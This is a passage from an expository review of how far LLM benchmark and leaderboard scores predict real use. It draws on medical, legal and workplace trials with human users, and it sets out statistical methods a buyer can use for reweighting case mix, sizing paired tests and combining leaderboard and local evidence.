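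Outcome assumptions concern what people do with a model's answers and what happens next. In one study that Raman and colleagues describe, health workers used a language model while deciding which patients to test for conditions such as malaria. The workers reconsidered their decisions and preferred the notes they wrote with its help, so the model was a success judged by their opinions. But they got no better at giving tests to the patients who needed them.

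Raman and colleagues argue that no benchmark, however well designed, can show whether outcome assumptions hold. That seems right for a benchmark that contains only conversations, though past data on the same outcome could still help. In analyzing one trial, they attribute about half of the shortfall between test and use to each group of assumptions.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) describes a partial check on whether a cheap score still predicts an outcome that costs more to measure. The method learns the relationship between the two from one system, then tests whether its average prediction error is zero for a new system. On 4,961 prompts from Arena, the relationship held for a copy of the original system, a premium model and a version with a different prompt. It failed for a system designed to be unhelpful, whose true scores were 0.31 lower than predicted.

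A deliberately unhelpful system should be easy to detect, and the expensive outcome in this experiment was only GPT-5's judgment. The method also needs some true outcomes for every new system, and an average error of zero can hide errors that cancel out. But a hospital could use the method to check whether an automatic grader's scores still match its doctors' ratings after a model update.

### Why an overall score can't be reweighted

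If the clinic knows only that A scored 88.0% on a benchmark where 80% of messages are routine, it can't work out how A would score on its own messages, of which 40% are routine. A might have scored 100% on routine messages and 40% on complex ones, which would give 64% at the clinic. Or it might have scored 85% on routine messages and 100% on complex ones, which would give 94%. B's overall score of 87.6% is consistent with anything from 62.8% to 93.8% at the clinic. These ranges are almost identical, so the clinic can learn practically nothing from the overall scores about which model would do better there.

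These bounds come from dividing the share of each kind of case at the clinic by its share in the benchmark. Complex messages make up 20% of the benchmark and 60% of the clinic's messages, a ratio of 3. Routine ones go from 80% to 40%, a ratio of 0.5. As long as the other conditions hold, the error rate at the clinic must be between 0.5 and 3 times the benchmark rate. A's 12% error rate on the benchmark therefore implies a rate between 6% and 36% at the clinic.

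A limit on how much the mix of cases differs between the benchmark and the place of use can be enough to show that a model is good enough. If a model makes errors on 1% of benchmark cases, and no kind of case is more than three times as common at the clinic as on the benchmark, its error rate at the clinic can't exceed 3%. Such a limit is almost never enough to rank two models with close scores, because the ranges of their possible error rates will overlap. To rank them, the buyer needs separate scores for each kind of case, or the results on individual questions.

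### How often the mix changes the ranking

Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks* by changing how much each prompt counted toward a benchmark score. They used four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models on each. They grouped prompts on which the same models tended to succeed or fail, then changed the weights according to those groups. Reweighting the prompts moved some models five places in the rankings.

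Ailem and colleagues also randomly reweighted the individual prompts 100,000 times. On three of the benchmarks, this changed models' accuracy by up to 10%. On ANLI, a test of whether one statement follows from another, the top two models swapped places in about half the weightings. On a benchmark of news summaries, fewer than 0.01% of comparisons reversed.

The random weights are weaker evidence about case mix than they seem, because drawing weights for individual prompts this way is a standard method of estimating sampling error, called the Bayesian bootstrap. Two models that swap places in half of the draws are close to tied, and with about 1,200 prompts, chance alone would produce a range of roughly ten points over so many draws. A clinic's cases differ from a benchmark's in the shares of whole groups, and random weights rarely change those shares much. If 20% of 1,200 prompts were complex,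 for example, random weights would almost never raise their share above 25%. The grouped weights are more informative, but the groups came from the models' own results instead of any user's needs.

A later paper, *Benchmarks Are Not Atomic* (2025), compares 15 open models on groups of questions that a buyer would recognize, sorting the questions from 54 benchmarks by subject, skill and other features. In 29.5% of the pairs of models, the order changed between science questions and questions on art and sports. Among pairs whose overall English scores were within five points, the typical pair differed by 1.2 points overall but by an average of 4.7 points across subjects. Some of the 4.7 points must be noise, because each subject has fewer questions than the whole set.

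General benchmarks differ in their mix of subjects. Humanities and social science make up 25.5% of the questions in Chatbot Arena (now Arena), but more than half of MMLU. On test sets built to imitate different mixes, a model's English score varied by an average of 3.4 points. That is larger than many of the gaps at the top of a leaderboard, although much of the variation may raise or lower all the models' scores together.

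Model rankings also changed when questions were chosen to match a particular use. For a legal chatbot, the test used English legal questions that called for reasoning and a written answer. Qwen3-30B-A3B moved from second to first, swapping places with the larger Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B, which could easily be chance. For a guide to traditional Korean art, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B stayed first, but different models took third and fifth place. The results suggest that the mix of questions affects which models belong on a shortlist, but they don't show that the model ranked first on the chosen questions does better with real clients.

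### When sound evidence doesn't form a chain

A buyer often has several relevant studies, none of which covers every step from benchmark to outcome. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, points out that good evidence for each step isn't necessarily good evidence for the whole chain.

In the first of two studies in one of Reynolds's examples, a model correctly answers 90% of legal questions when given the relevant texts. In the second, lawyers reviewing a research tool's drafts catch 99% of the invented citations. A fifth of the final memos could still be wrong, because the tool might omit the controlling case on 20% of requests. Neither study measured such omissions, because the first did not test the tool's search and the second counted only invented citations.

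Companies advertised legal research tools as free of hallucinations on the grounds that the tools drew on reliable legal databases. Reynolds reports that when researchers tested tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, they found hallucinations on more than 17% of queries. The databases may have been reliable, but nobody had shown that drawing on a reliable database makes a tool's statements reliable.

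Reynolds proposes an audit that compares the end of each study with the start of the next on five points: the system, the cases, the operating conditions, the outcome and the period. Any difference needs its own evidence. If all five match, the auditor checks whether the two studies' assumptions are compatible, including those about anything that changes the size of an effect. The auditor also checks that the final estimate includes the uncertainty from both studies and allows for anything they share, such as test questions.

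Two studies can match on all five points and still give the wrong answer together. Let b be a system's benchmark score, d the defects in its drafts and f the defects left in the final memos after review. Then

P(f | b) = Σd P(f | d, b) P(d | b)

A study of reviewers usually estimates P(f | d), the chance that a defect survives review, averaged over all the systems. Using that average in the formula assumes that reviewers catch the same share of defects whichever system wrote the draft. Reynolds warns that better systems may make mistakes that are harder to notice. The hypothetical numbers below, for 100 memos from each system, show how this could reverse the ranking of the systems. In this example, reviewers catch 25% of omitted cases and 95% of invented citations.

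| | Higher-scoring system | Lower-scoring system |
|---|---|---|
| Omitted cases in drafts | 8 | 2 |
| Invented citations in drafts | 2 | 18 |
| Defects predicted after review, from the average catch rate of 72% | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Actual defects after review | 6.1 | 2.4 |

The system with half as many defects in its drafts ends up with more than twice as many in its final memos. The remedy is to count omissions and invented citations separately, much as the clinic had to do with routine and complex messages. Reynolds accepts that a skeptic could call this a mismatch in outcomes from the start, since "defect" was too broad a term. In practice, somebody has to suspect a difference between the two kinds of defect before they can look for it.

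Reynolds also works through a longer case with invented results. A group of employment lawyers in Ontario wants to use a research tool for two kinds of request: whether a termination clause is enforceable, and how much notice an employee should get. Two lawyers list the authorities each answer must cite, and the firm then tests the tool on 200 past requests of each kind. It approves a use only if the 95% upper bound on the rate of defects remaining after review is below 3% and every citation can be traced to a source.

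| Request | Drafts with defects | Final memos with defects | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | Supported |
| Termination clause, with irrelevant cases added to the search results | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | Unresolved |
| Notice period | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | Rejected |

The second row is unresolved because two defects in 200 give an upper bound of 3.11%. The firm could resolve it by testing more requests. The lawyers caught 97% of the defective termination memos but only 65% of the defective notice memos, so a single catch rate would have been misleading even within employment law.

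These verdicts don't depend on the system's benchmark score. The firm tested only one system, so the results can't show whether higher-scoring systems have fewer defects. Reynolds calls this approach "replacement" because the firm uses direct evidence from its own work instead of inferring from the benchmark. It settles the adequacy claim for termination clauses, but to learn anything about how systems rank, the firm would have to run several on the same requests. The test is also expensive because lawyers have to check hundreds of memos, though Reynolds says that narrower claims could need less testing.

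Reynolds gives another reason to keep detailed results. In one study, researchers added irrelevant text to benchmark questions and compared the scores before and after. Across 32 combinations of model and benchmark, the median net change was about 0.7 points. But individual questions changed by an average of 6.8 points in either direction in the median combination, and gains on some offset losses on others. A buyer whose cases resemble the questions that got worse would be wrongly reassured by the stable average.

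### Conditions for the three claims

A buyer needs both measurement invariance and transportability to some degree, but how much of each depends on the claim.

| Condition | Order: A is better than B | Size: A is better by this much | Adequacy: A is good enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair measurement | Any advantage the test gives A is too small to explain its lead | The test favors neither model | The test doesn't inflate A's score |
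| Relevant ability, if the test lacks the buyer's kinds of case | B's specific ability doesn't outweigh A's general ability | The buyer knows how much the task depends on general ability, and how the models' specific abilities differ | The buyer also knows the average model's score on the task |
| Case mix | A leads at every plausible mix | The buyer knows the mix and the gap on each kind of case | The buyer knows the mix and A's score on each kind of case |
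| Overlap | There are too few untested cases to put B ahead | Untested cases could barely change the gap | The test covers every kind of case on which errors could be serious |
| Stability, including prompts, tools and versions | Changes between test and use don't put B ahead | Changes affect both models equally | A performs as well in use as in the test |
| Outcome | A's better test results lead to better real results | The buyer can convert a test gap into a real one | The buyer can convert A's score and has a standard to compare it with |

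The second row applies to buyers who rely on a general leaderboard. The rows on case mix and overlap apply to those who have a test of the target task. Both groups need fair measurement, stability and the right outcome. Some problems break two conditions. A leaked question, for example, makes the test unfair. It also makes the result unstable, because the model won't have seen the clinic's messages in advance.

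If two models' benchmark scores are very far apart, their order could stay the same under any plausible change in the case mix or the tools. A one-point gap is a reliable guide to their order only if the case mix and the tools both match the benchmark's almost exactly, and a buyer can rarely show that even one of them does.

A clinic that has tested A thoroughly on its own messages can find it adequate without knowing anything about B, so adequacy is not just a stronger version of the other two claims.

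A buyer can check several of these conditions by reading old messages, counting how often each kind of case occurs, and running both models with the prompts and tools it plans to use. To check the outcome condition, the buyer usually has to watch people work with the model.

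## What changes when people use the model

Two models that score very differently when tested alone can give people almost the same results, because people decide what to tell a model and what to do with its answer. They leave out symptoms, ignore good advice and sometimes correct bad advice. Any of these can affect one model more than another, so the gap between them can shrink, vanish, reverse or grow.

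Let q be the chance that a model gives somebody the right answer and k the chance that the person then keeps it. Let c be the chance that the person ends up right anyway when the model doesn't give the right answer. The person is then right with probability

qk + (1 − q)c

If k and c are the same for both models, the gap between their users is

(q_A − q_B)(k − c)

Suppose model A gives the right answer 90% of the time and model B 70%. If users of either model are right 80% of the time when the model is right and 30% of the time when it is wrong, A's users will be right 75% of the time and B's 65%. The 20-point gap between the models becomes a 10-point gap between their users. A's users will stay ahead as long as people are right more often when the model is right than when it is wrong, but the gap will usually be smaller than the one between the models.

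The full gap between two models carries over to people's results only if they accept every answer, right or wrong. The gap can shrink because people catch the weaker model's mistakes, which is good, or because they reject the stronger model's correct answers, which is bad.

The models' ranking can reverse if people respond to them differently. If A lists the right answer among eight possibilities, its users might choose it only half the time. They would be right 48% of the time, 17 points below B's users. The gap can also grow, for example if A is better than B at drawing out missing symptoms.

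### A 25-point gap on exam questions

*ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) measured the gap between GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b with and without users. Online workers answered 396 MMLU questions on math, physics and moral judgments by chatting with one of the two models. When the models answered alone, GPT-4o led by 25 points. Its lead was 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot and 5 among people who first had to try the question themselves.

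If the models had been right as often in conversation as in the test, k − c would have been 0.36 for the first group and 0.2 for the second. But conversation also changed how often the models were right. People often left out part of the question, while benchmark prompts always include all of it. People also sometimes spotted errors in the model's reasoning, and Llama made more of these errors than GPT-4o. On the math questions, people using GPT-4o did worse than GPT-4o alone, while people using Llama did about as well as Llama alone.

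The better model still did better, so the claim about rank order held. But these two models were far apart. If a gap of only two points shrank in the same proportion, users would see a difference of less than one point.

The answer format Chang and colleagues used to test the models alone also affected how closely the scores matched users' accuracy. The average gap was 21 points when the models could answer only with a letter and 10 points when they could write a full answer.

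### Three models and 1,298 members of the public

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a worse result from a medical trial in which 1,298 people in the UK imagined having the symptoms in one of ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain. Participants chose one of five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions.

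The researchers randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or a control group with no assigned model. Participants could complete two scenarios, and each of the four groups supplied 600 answers. People in the control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models.

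| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right level of care, model alone | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% | – |
| Relevant condition named, model alone | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% | – |
| Relevant condition mentioned by the model in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% | – |
| Relevant conditions in each participant's answer (95% interval) | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 | 0.55 to 0.67 |

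People using the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, compared with an average of 94.9% for the models alone. They chose the right level of care in fewer than 44.2% of cases, compared with 56.3% for the models alone. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as people using the models, and had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

GPT-4o's 16-point lead over Llama 3 in choosing care shrank or disappeared when people used the models. The paper's test statistics imply that each group with a model was within about two points of the control group, and that GPT-4o's and Llama 3's users were at most about three points apart. The margin of error on such a difference is about six points, so a small lead may have survived, but a 16-point lead did not.

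The results for naming conditions are harder to interpret. Llama 3 did best without users, Command R+ mentioned a relevant condition most often in conversation, and GPT-4o's users listed the most relevant conditions. Most of these differences could be due to chance. The difference between GPT-4o's users and Command R+'s may be real, since the two intervals barely overlap. Command R+ was also the weakest of the three models without users.

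Bean and colleagues checked whether tests without human participants would have predicted the failures. They scored the models on 236 MedQA exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases models scored above 80% where participants using them scored below 20%. They also replaced the participants with GPT-4o playing a patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, but they did poorly on different scenarios than people did. Both checks mainly compare scenarios, so they don't show how well an exam would rank a larger set of models.

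The participants weren't ill and earned only £2.25 each, so they may have taken less care than people with real symptoms would. The models are also old, since the trial ran from August to October 2024, and nobody seems to have published a direct repeat with newer ones. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published in August 2026, still relies on the original results.

### Where the right answers were lost

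Raman and colleagues used this trial to estimate how much of the fall from 95% to 34% came from assumptions about the conversation (task assumptions) and how much from assumptions about what people do afterwards (outcome assumptions). They started with the benchmark and made it more realistic one step at a time.

| Setting | Relevant condition named | Loss in points | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
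| Question written by doctors | 95% | – | – |
| Question written by patients, one message | 83% | 12 | Task: the questions resemble real ones |
| Patients' questions over several turns | 64% | 19 | Task: one message is enough |
| Real users' own answers | 34% | 30 | Outcome: the model's answer is the final decision |

More turns made the models worse, even though people can add details as they go. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with incomplete information. Only 7 of those 16 users supplied more symptoms later. In two conversations, the model was right at first but added wrong suggestions when the user gave more details. Some people also asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which did little to prompt other suggestions from the model.

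The last 30 points of the loss came after the models had mentioned a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they chose only slightly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random.

The split between 12 and 19 points depends on the order of the steps. Suppose the models would have scored 90% on doctors' questions spread over several turns. Adding the extra turns first would then attribute only 5 points to them and 26 to patients' wording. The total for task assumptions would still be 31 points, which is why Raman and colleagues put more weight on the total.

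But even the total for the task assumptions depends on taking both task steps before the outcome step. In the trial, people ended up with a relevant condition about 53% as often as the models mentioned one (34/64). If the same ratio had held for the models' answers to doctors' questions, performance would have fallen from 95% to about 50%. The outcome assumption would then account for 45 points and the task assumptions for only 16. The roughly equal split is therefore a poor guide to whether a developer should work on how a model interviews people or on how it presents its advice.

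The split also bears only on the adequacy claim, because it doesn't compare one model with another.

### Thirteen models at work

Experiments with more models show that the gap can persist in one kind of work and disappear in another. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2024), 300 professional translators completed 1,800 tasks with one of 13 models or with none. With a model trained on ten times as much computation, translators worked 12.3% faster and their grades were 0.18 standard deviations higher. The gains were four times as large for less skilled translators, so the same gap between models matters more for some users than for others.

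A second experiment, also titled *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (Merali, 2025), had a different result. It gave more than 500 consultants, data analysts and managers either one of 13 models or no model. On analysis and writing tasks, the grades of models working alone rose by about half a point on a seven-point scale for every tenfold increase in training computation, but people using the models averaged about 4.35 whichever model they had.

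People improved the weaker models' drafts, which would have received a grade of about 3.5 unedited. The strongest models' drafts would have received between 5 and 6, but people made them worse. This is surprising because a grade of 5 doubled participants' pay, so they could have doubled it by submitting the draft unchanged. Perhaps they couldn't tell that the draft was better than their own version.

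The lack of a significant trend doesn't prove that quality was exactly flat, and training computation is only a rough stand-in for a leaderboard score. Each year of model progress still cut the time per task by about 8%. A company that compared only the quality of its staff's work would miss this benefit, though a hospital might not want to pay for faster advice that is no safer.

### Good advice that doctors left out

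Training in the subject doesn't remove the problem. In the randomized study that accompanied the NOHARM benchmark, Wu and colleagues had 101 generalist physicians write management plans for real requests to specialists. Each physician handled six cases: two without AI, two with GPT-5.4 in a chat window, and two with any resource they liked. The order varied, and the researchers graded all 606 plans the same way as the models' answers.

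Physicians scored higher when they had access to AI. The difference was larger between physicians who actually used it and those who didn't, but that comparison is less reliable because those who chose to use it may have differed in skill or faced different cases. Even with AI, physicians scored below leading models working alone.

The main reason seems to be that the physicians left out much of what GPT-5.4 suggested. If they had added every suggestion to their own plans, they would have scored higher than they did, and higher than GPT-5.4 did with their prompts. Their plans evidently included useful steps that the model had missed. They exchanged an average of only 1.8 messages per case with the model, but those who sent more did no better.

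Some of the shortfall may come from NOHARM's strict grader, since a physician may not bother to write down routine follow-up. But the instructions asked for complete plans, and the models received nearly the same instructions. The researchers supplied only one model, so the study shows that AI can help physicians, but not whether a higher-ranked model would have helped more.

### Approval without better testing

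*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial of health workers that Raman and colleagues use as an example. The trial took place in two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, from January to May 2025. For each of 660 patients, a community health worker wrote a care plan, received a language model's comments and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and later compared the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

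The workers said the model helped them provide better care for 95% of patients. They changed their prescriptions for 54% and their choice of tests for 33%. But the physicians found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. The share of plans with a missing medication fell by 2.5 percentage points, from 38.3%, while the number of tests that physicians considered useless rose from 8.0 to 10.2 per 100 patients.

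Laboratory tests provided a check that didn't depend on the physicians' opinions.

| Condition | Change in tests after the model's advice | Positive results among those tests | Share of all screened patients with the condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 31 fewer | 1 | 2.6% |
| Urinary tract infection | 15 more | 1 | 4.2% |
| Anemia | 27 more | 1 | 10.9% |

If the advice had directed tests to the right patients, the added tests should have been positive much more often than average, and the canceled ones less often. Neither happened, although one positive result per condition is too few to measure the effect precisely. Dropping 30 unnecessary malaria tests was still a saving. The model had advised confirming a positive malaria test before starting treatment, so the worker was mistaken in dropping the test that would have been positive.

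The model made 3.8 suggestions per patient. Judged against the physician's plan, 53% of the suggestions would have improved the worker's plan, 35% would have made it worse, and the rest were unclear. Workers followed about 37% of the helpful suggestions and 34% of the harmful ones, so they hardly distinguished between the two. The physicians in the NOHARM study would have done better by accepting every suggestion, but if these workers had done the same, they would have adopted many harmful ones.

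The workers' notes also limited the model's advice. When the researchers replaced the workers' notes on symptoms with the physicians' notes, the model's helpful suggestions about tests rose from 0.37 to 0.47 per patient and its harmful ones fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Even then, the model made more than one suggestion per patient that moved the plan away from the physician's.

The choice of judge affected the result too. Academic doctors who read the notes for 59 selected patients found that the share of plans with errors was 16 percentage points lower after revision. The physicians who had met the same patients saw no significant improvement. The academic doctors gave more credit for treating high blood pressure, and they may have been right about the long-term risk. But a clinic that relied on its workers' opinions, or on a review of the notes, would have judged the model a clear success.

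### Whether better models need less from their users

Newer models might avoid many of these failures by asking users for the missing symptom, then stating the urgent advice so plainly that nobody overlooks it. Doctors have long relied on such questions. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* cites a classic study in which doctors had already reached the final diagnosis for 66 of 80 new patients after reading the referral letter and taking the patient's history.

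The best evidence for this reply comes from a Google study. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users with real symptoms to one of five versions of a chatbot built on Gemini. One version answered health questions and let the user lead. The other four drew out more information before giving a final list of possible diagnoses. All four were more accurate than the first, including the right diagnosis in their top five 28% more often on average.

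This supports the idea that a model can make up for what people forget to mention. But the gain came from different instructions, so a clinic might get more from changing its prompt than from buying a model a few places higher on a leaderboard. Breda and colleagues also scored the chatbot's diagnoses rather than what people did about them, and they relied on participants to report what their own clinicians had found. Their study therefore covers the conversation, where Raman and colleagues found a loss of 31 points, but not the decision that followed, where they found the other 30.

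The evidence about decisions is less encouraging. Merali's professionals did no better work with stronger models, and the NOHARM physicians left out good advice from a model released about two years after GPT-4o. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* describes an evaluation in which ChatGPT Health, a newer system, directed more than half of emergencies to an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of to the emergency department. In borderline cases, adding that family or friends had played down the symptoms greatly changed its recommendations, mostly toward less urgent care.

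Raman and colleagues respond that high-stakes uses need proper evaluation however capable models become. That is a good reason to keep testing, but it doesn't show that performance will keep dropping when people use the models. To settle that, researchers would need to run a trial that compares similar people using an old model and a new one, and record their decisions as well as their conversations.

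If users do trust better models more, k will rise and more of the leaderboard gap will show up in users' accuracy. But people who accept more right answers may also accept more wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 95% of the time, and growing trust raises k from 0.55 to 0.95 while lowering c from 0.30 to 0.05, its users will go from being right 54% of the time to about 90%. In the 5% of cases where the model is wrong, however, they will be right only 5% of the time, down from 30%, which could be dangerous in a clinic if those cases include heart attacks.

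## What evaluation should replace the leaderboard

A clinic that needs a model for sorting patients' messages can't wait for somebody to run the perfect study. But it can start with the cheap questions and use each answer to decide whether the next one is worth paying for. A reasonable order is:

1. Use general scores to draw up a shortlist.
2. Define the decision and the cost of each kind of error.
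3. Collect real cases, including extra dangerous ones, and reweight the results.
4. Test the complete systems on the same cases and compare them in pairs.
5. Run the best system silently beside current practice.
6. Run a trial in which people use it.
7. Monitor it after adoption.

A firm that wants help with routine letters could stop after the fourth step. The later steps are for work where errors are serious and people act on output they cannot check.

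### The shortlist

Leaderboards are most useful for ruling models out. If general scores correlate at 0.64 with performance on the target task, a model two standard deviations behind the leader has a 12% chance of outperforming the leader on it, while a model 0.2 behind has a 45% chance. The clinic could consider every model within about one standard deviation of the top that meets its requirements for price, speed and privacy, then pick four or five from different developers. It should also include the option of buying nothing, and specialized products that general leaderboards leave out, such as the clinical search tools that did best on NOHARM.

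A leaderboard that ranked models by predictive validity would be a better filter, but so far it is only a proposal. For now, a buyer needs to know which existing benchmarks resemble its own work. Raman and colleagues suggest that benchmark designers publish a BenchmarkCard, a short form with facts about the test. It states who wrote the examples, whether each example contains all the necessary information, whether the model gets one message or a conversation, whether the model's answer counts as the final decision, and what outcome the designers measured. The buyer then notes beside each answer whether it also holds in its own setting.

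Raman and colleagues filled in a card for the medical scenarios from the trial with 1,298 members of the public, and almost every row showed a mismatch between the benchmark and real use. But a card doesn't show how much each mismatch matters, and Raman and colleagues have not tested whether cards lead to better choices.

### The decision and the costs of error

In the example of 1,000 messages about chest pain, model A missed 10 of the 20 heart attacks and raised 30 false alarms, while model B missed 2 and raised 58. B caught 8 more heart attacks but raised 28 more false alarms, so it is the better choice if missing a heart attack is more than 3.5 times as bad as a false alarm.

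Any doctor would agree that it is, so the clinic only needs to know whether the ratio is above or below the break-even point. It doesn't need an exact ratio, unlike Wu and colleagues, who had to choose one when they set NOHARM's severity weights. If reasonable people at the clinic disagree about which side of the break-even point the ratio falls on, more testing won't settle it.

The clinic should also write down what would count as good enough before it sees any results, because with five models and ten measures, some model will look impressive on something. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), which covers trials with human users, recommends that researchers choose a single main outcome in advance and state how large an effect would matter in practice. Both steps are sensible for a buyer's own tests.

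### Choosing the cases

A random sample of 400 chest-pain messages would include about 8 heart attacks. If model A misses half of all heart attacks, the estimate of its miss rate would have a standard error of 18 points, making it almost useless. The clinic should instead take 100 heart-attack messages and 300 others from its records, which would reduce the standard error to 5 points.

Raw accuracy on this sample would be misleading, because heart attacks make up 25% of it but only 2% of real messages. A would score 85% and B 93%. To estimate accuracy in ordinary use, the clinic multiplies each model's accuracy on heart attacks by 0.02 and its accuracy on the rest by 0.98, then adds the two, which gives about 96% for A and 94% for B. These estimates are about as precise as those from 400 random messages, so in this example the clinic learns more about heart attacks without losing precision.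 The reweighting is valid only under the usual conditions for applying a result from one setting to another, such as having the right categories of case.

The clinic should identify heart attacks from later hospital diagnoses rather than from what its staff flagged at the time. Relying on staff flags would leave out the heart attacks that staff missed, which are the cases where a model could help most. Finding 100 heart attacks would take about 5,000 past messages, so a small clinic may have to pool cases with other clinics.

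### How many cases

When two models take the same test, the cases that both get right or both get wrong carry no information about which is better. All the evidence comes from the discordant cases, which only one model gets right. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), an audit of tests in which models answer questions about videos, gives a convenient formula for the smallest difference that a paired comparison has an 80% chance of detecting at the usual 5% significance level:

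smallest detectable difference = 2.802 × √(share of discordant cases / n)

In one of the audit's comparisons, one model was right and the other wrong on 35 of 200 questions, so the test could reliably detect only differences of 8.3 points or more. Solving the same formula for sample size gives the number of cases a buyer needs to detect a given difference.

| Share of discordant cases | 5-point difference | 3-point difference | 2-point difference |
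|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 310 | 870 | 1,960 |
| 15% | 470 | 1,310 | 2,940 |
| 25% | 790 | 2,180 | 4,910 |

In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) compared 40 pairs of models on an older public leaderboard and found that the paired formula typically required less than half as many cases as one that treats the two models' results as independent (the median ratio was 2.15). Even with pairing, 4 of the 9 gaps between neighbors in a top ten on MMLU-Pro were too small to detect reliably with its 12,032 questions. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala accounted for questions in the same subject tending to favor the same model. A clinic's test has the same problem if many of its messages come from the same few patients.

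Buyers should be careful with online sample-size calculators because most assume independent samples. Kotawala gives an example in which two models have accuracies of 65% and 60%, and their results have a correlation of 0.3. The correct number of cases is 1,028, but it is easy to get 515 by making a mistake when adjusting for pairing in the output of three common tools.

Rare errors need a different calculation. A system that makes no severe errors in 300 cases could still have a true rate near 1%, because at that rate it would have a 5% chance of making none (0.99^300 is 0.049). As a rule of thumb, zero errors in n cases leaves a rate of up to about 3/n. To bring that limit down to 0.1%, the clinic would need 3,000 cases without a severe error.

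Oversampling helps here too. If a model catches all 100 heart attacks in the sample, its miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. But heart attacks are only 2% of messages, so missed heart attacks would make up at most about 0.06% of all messages. A random sample would need about 5,000 messages to support the same conclusion.

### What the leaderboard adds to a local test

A buyer who has tested two models on its own cases doesn't have to throw the leaderboard away. Suppose model A leads by 0.5 standard deviations on a leaderboard that has a correlation of 0.64 with the target task, and scores on that task have a standard deviation of 8 points. The assumptions behind the win-probability formula then predict that A will lead on the task by

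0.64 × 0.5 × 8 = 2.6 points,

with a standard deviation of 8 × √(2(1 − 0.64²)), or 8.7 points.

A paired test with 15% discordant cases has a standard error of about √(1,500/n) points, which is also 8.7 when n is 20. The leaderboard is therefore about as informative as a test on 20 of the buyer's own cases. If the correlation were 0.9, it would be about as informative as a test on 60.

Now suppose the buyer tests both models on 400 cases. Only A is right on 24 of them and only B is right on 36, so A's measured lead is −3 points, with a standard error of 1.9. To combine the two estimates, the buyer weights each by one over its variance:

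(2.6/8.7² − 3/1.9²) / (1/8.7² + 1/1.9²) ≈ −2.7

Adding the leaderboard result changes the estimate by only 0.3 points and lowers the chance that B is really better from 94% to 93%. Even if A had led the leaderboard by two standard deviations, the combined estimate would be about −2.4, so a moderately large local test nearly always outweighs the leaderboard.

The calculation treats the correlation as exactly 0.64, although the interval around that estimate is wide. It also ignores anything else the buyer knows. For example, a buyer who has heard that B's developer hired hundreds of nurses to write training examples should expect a smaller lead for A from the start.

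### What a small test is worth

Demonstrating a five-point difference takes 470 expert-checked cases, which few clinics or law firms can afford. But a buyer who has to pick one of two similarly priced models anyway just wants to pick the better one more often, and a small test is surprisingly good for that.

Under the same assumptions, a buyer who always picks the leaderboard's leader loses an average of 2.3 points compared with always picking the better model. Testing both models and choosing the one with the better combined estimate recovers most of that loss.

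| Cases tested | Average improvement over picking the leader |
|---|---|
| 20 | 1.4 points |
| 50 | 1.8 points |
| 100 | 2.1 points |
| 400 | 2.3 points |

Testing on 50 cases gives nearly 80% of the possible benefit, which is 18 fewer mistakes in every 1,000 messages. Two experts could probably grade that many cases in a day or two. Large samples are needed for claims that a model is adequate and for rare disasters, where a small test is of little use.

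Experts can also save time by skipping cases where the two models give the same answer, since these can't affect the comparison. If A and B assign the same urgency to 80% of 470 messages, only 94 need a doctor's judgment. But somebody has to check at least a sample of the agreements to find out whether either model is good enough, because both could be wrong.

The winner's curse applies to a buyer's own tests too. If five models were equally good, the top scorer on a 400-case test would still beat their average by about 1.6 points by chance. Judging whether the winner is good enough on the basis of fresh cases from the silent run avoids this bias.

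### Borrowing from other fields

A hospital with 50 triage cases might also have results from tests in cardiology, pediatrics and pharmacy. Statistical models can use results from one field to improve estimates in another, much as the leaderboard adds to a local test. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for doing this and applies it to 4,272 language models and 56 MMLU subjects.

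Each model gets an ability for every subject and one general ability. The method looks for the values that minimize

misfit to the answers + λ × (sum over subjects of √(1 − r²)),

where r is the correlation between the models' abilities in a subject and their general abilities. The second term penalizes subjects for ranking the models differently from the whole. If λ is zero, every subject stands alone, and estimates for a short test are noisy. If λ is enormous, all the subjects have to share a single ranking, which reduces noise but ignores any real differences between them. Xie and colleagues choose λ by checking which value best predicts answers they have held back.

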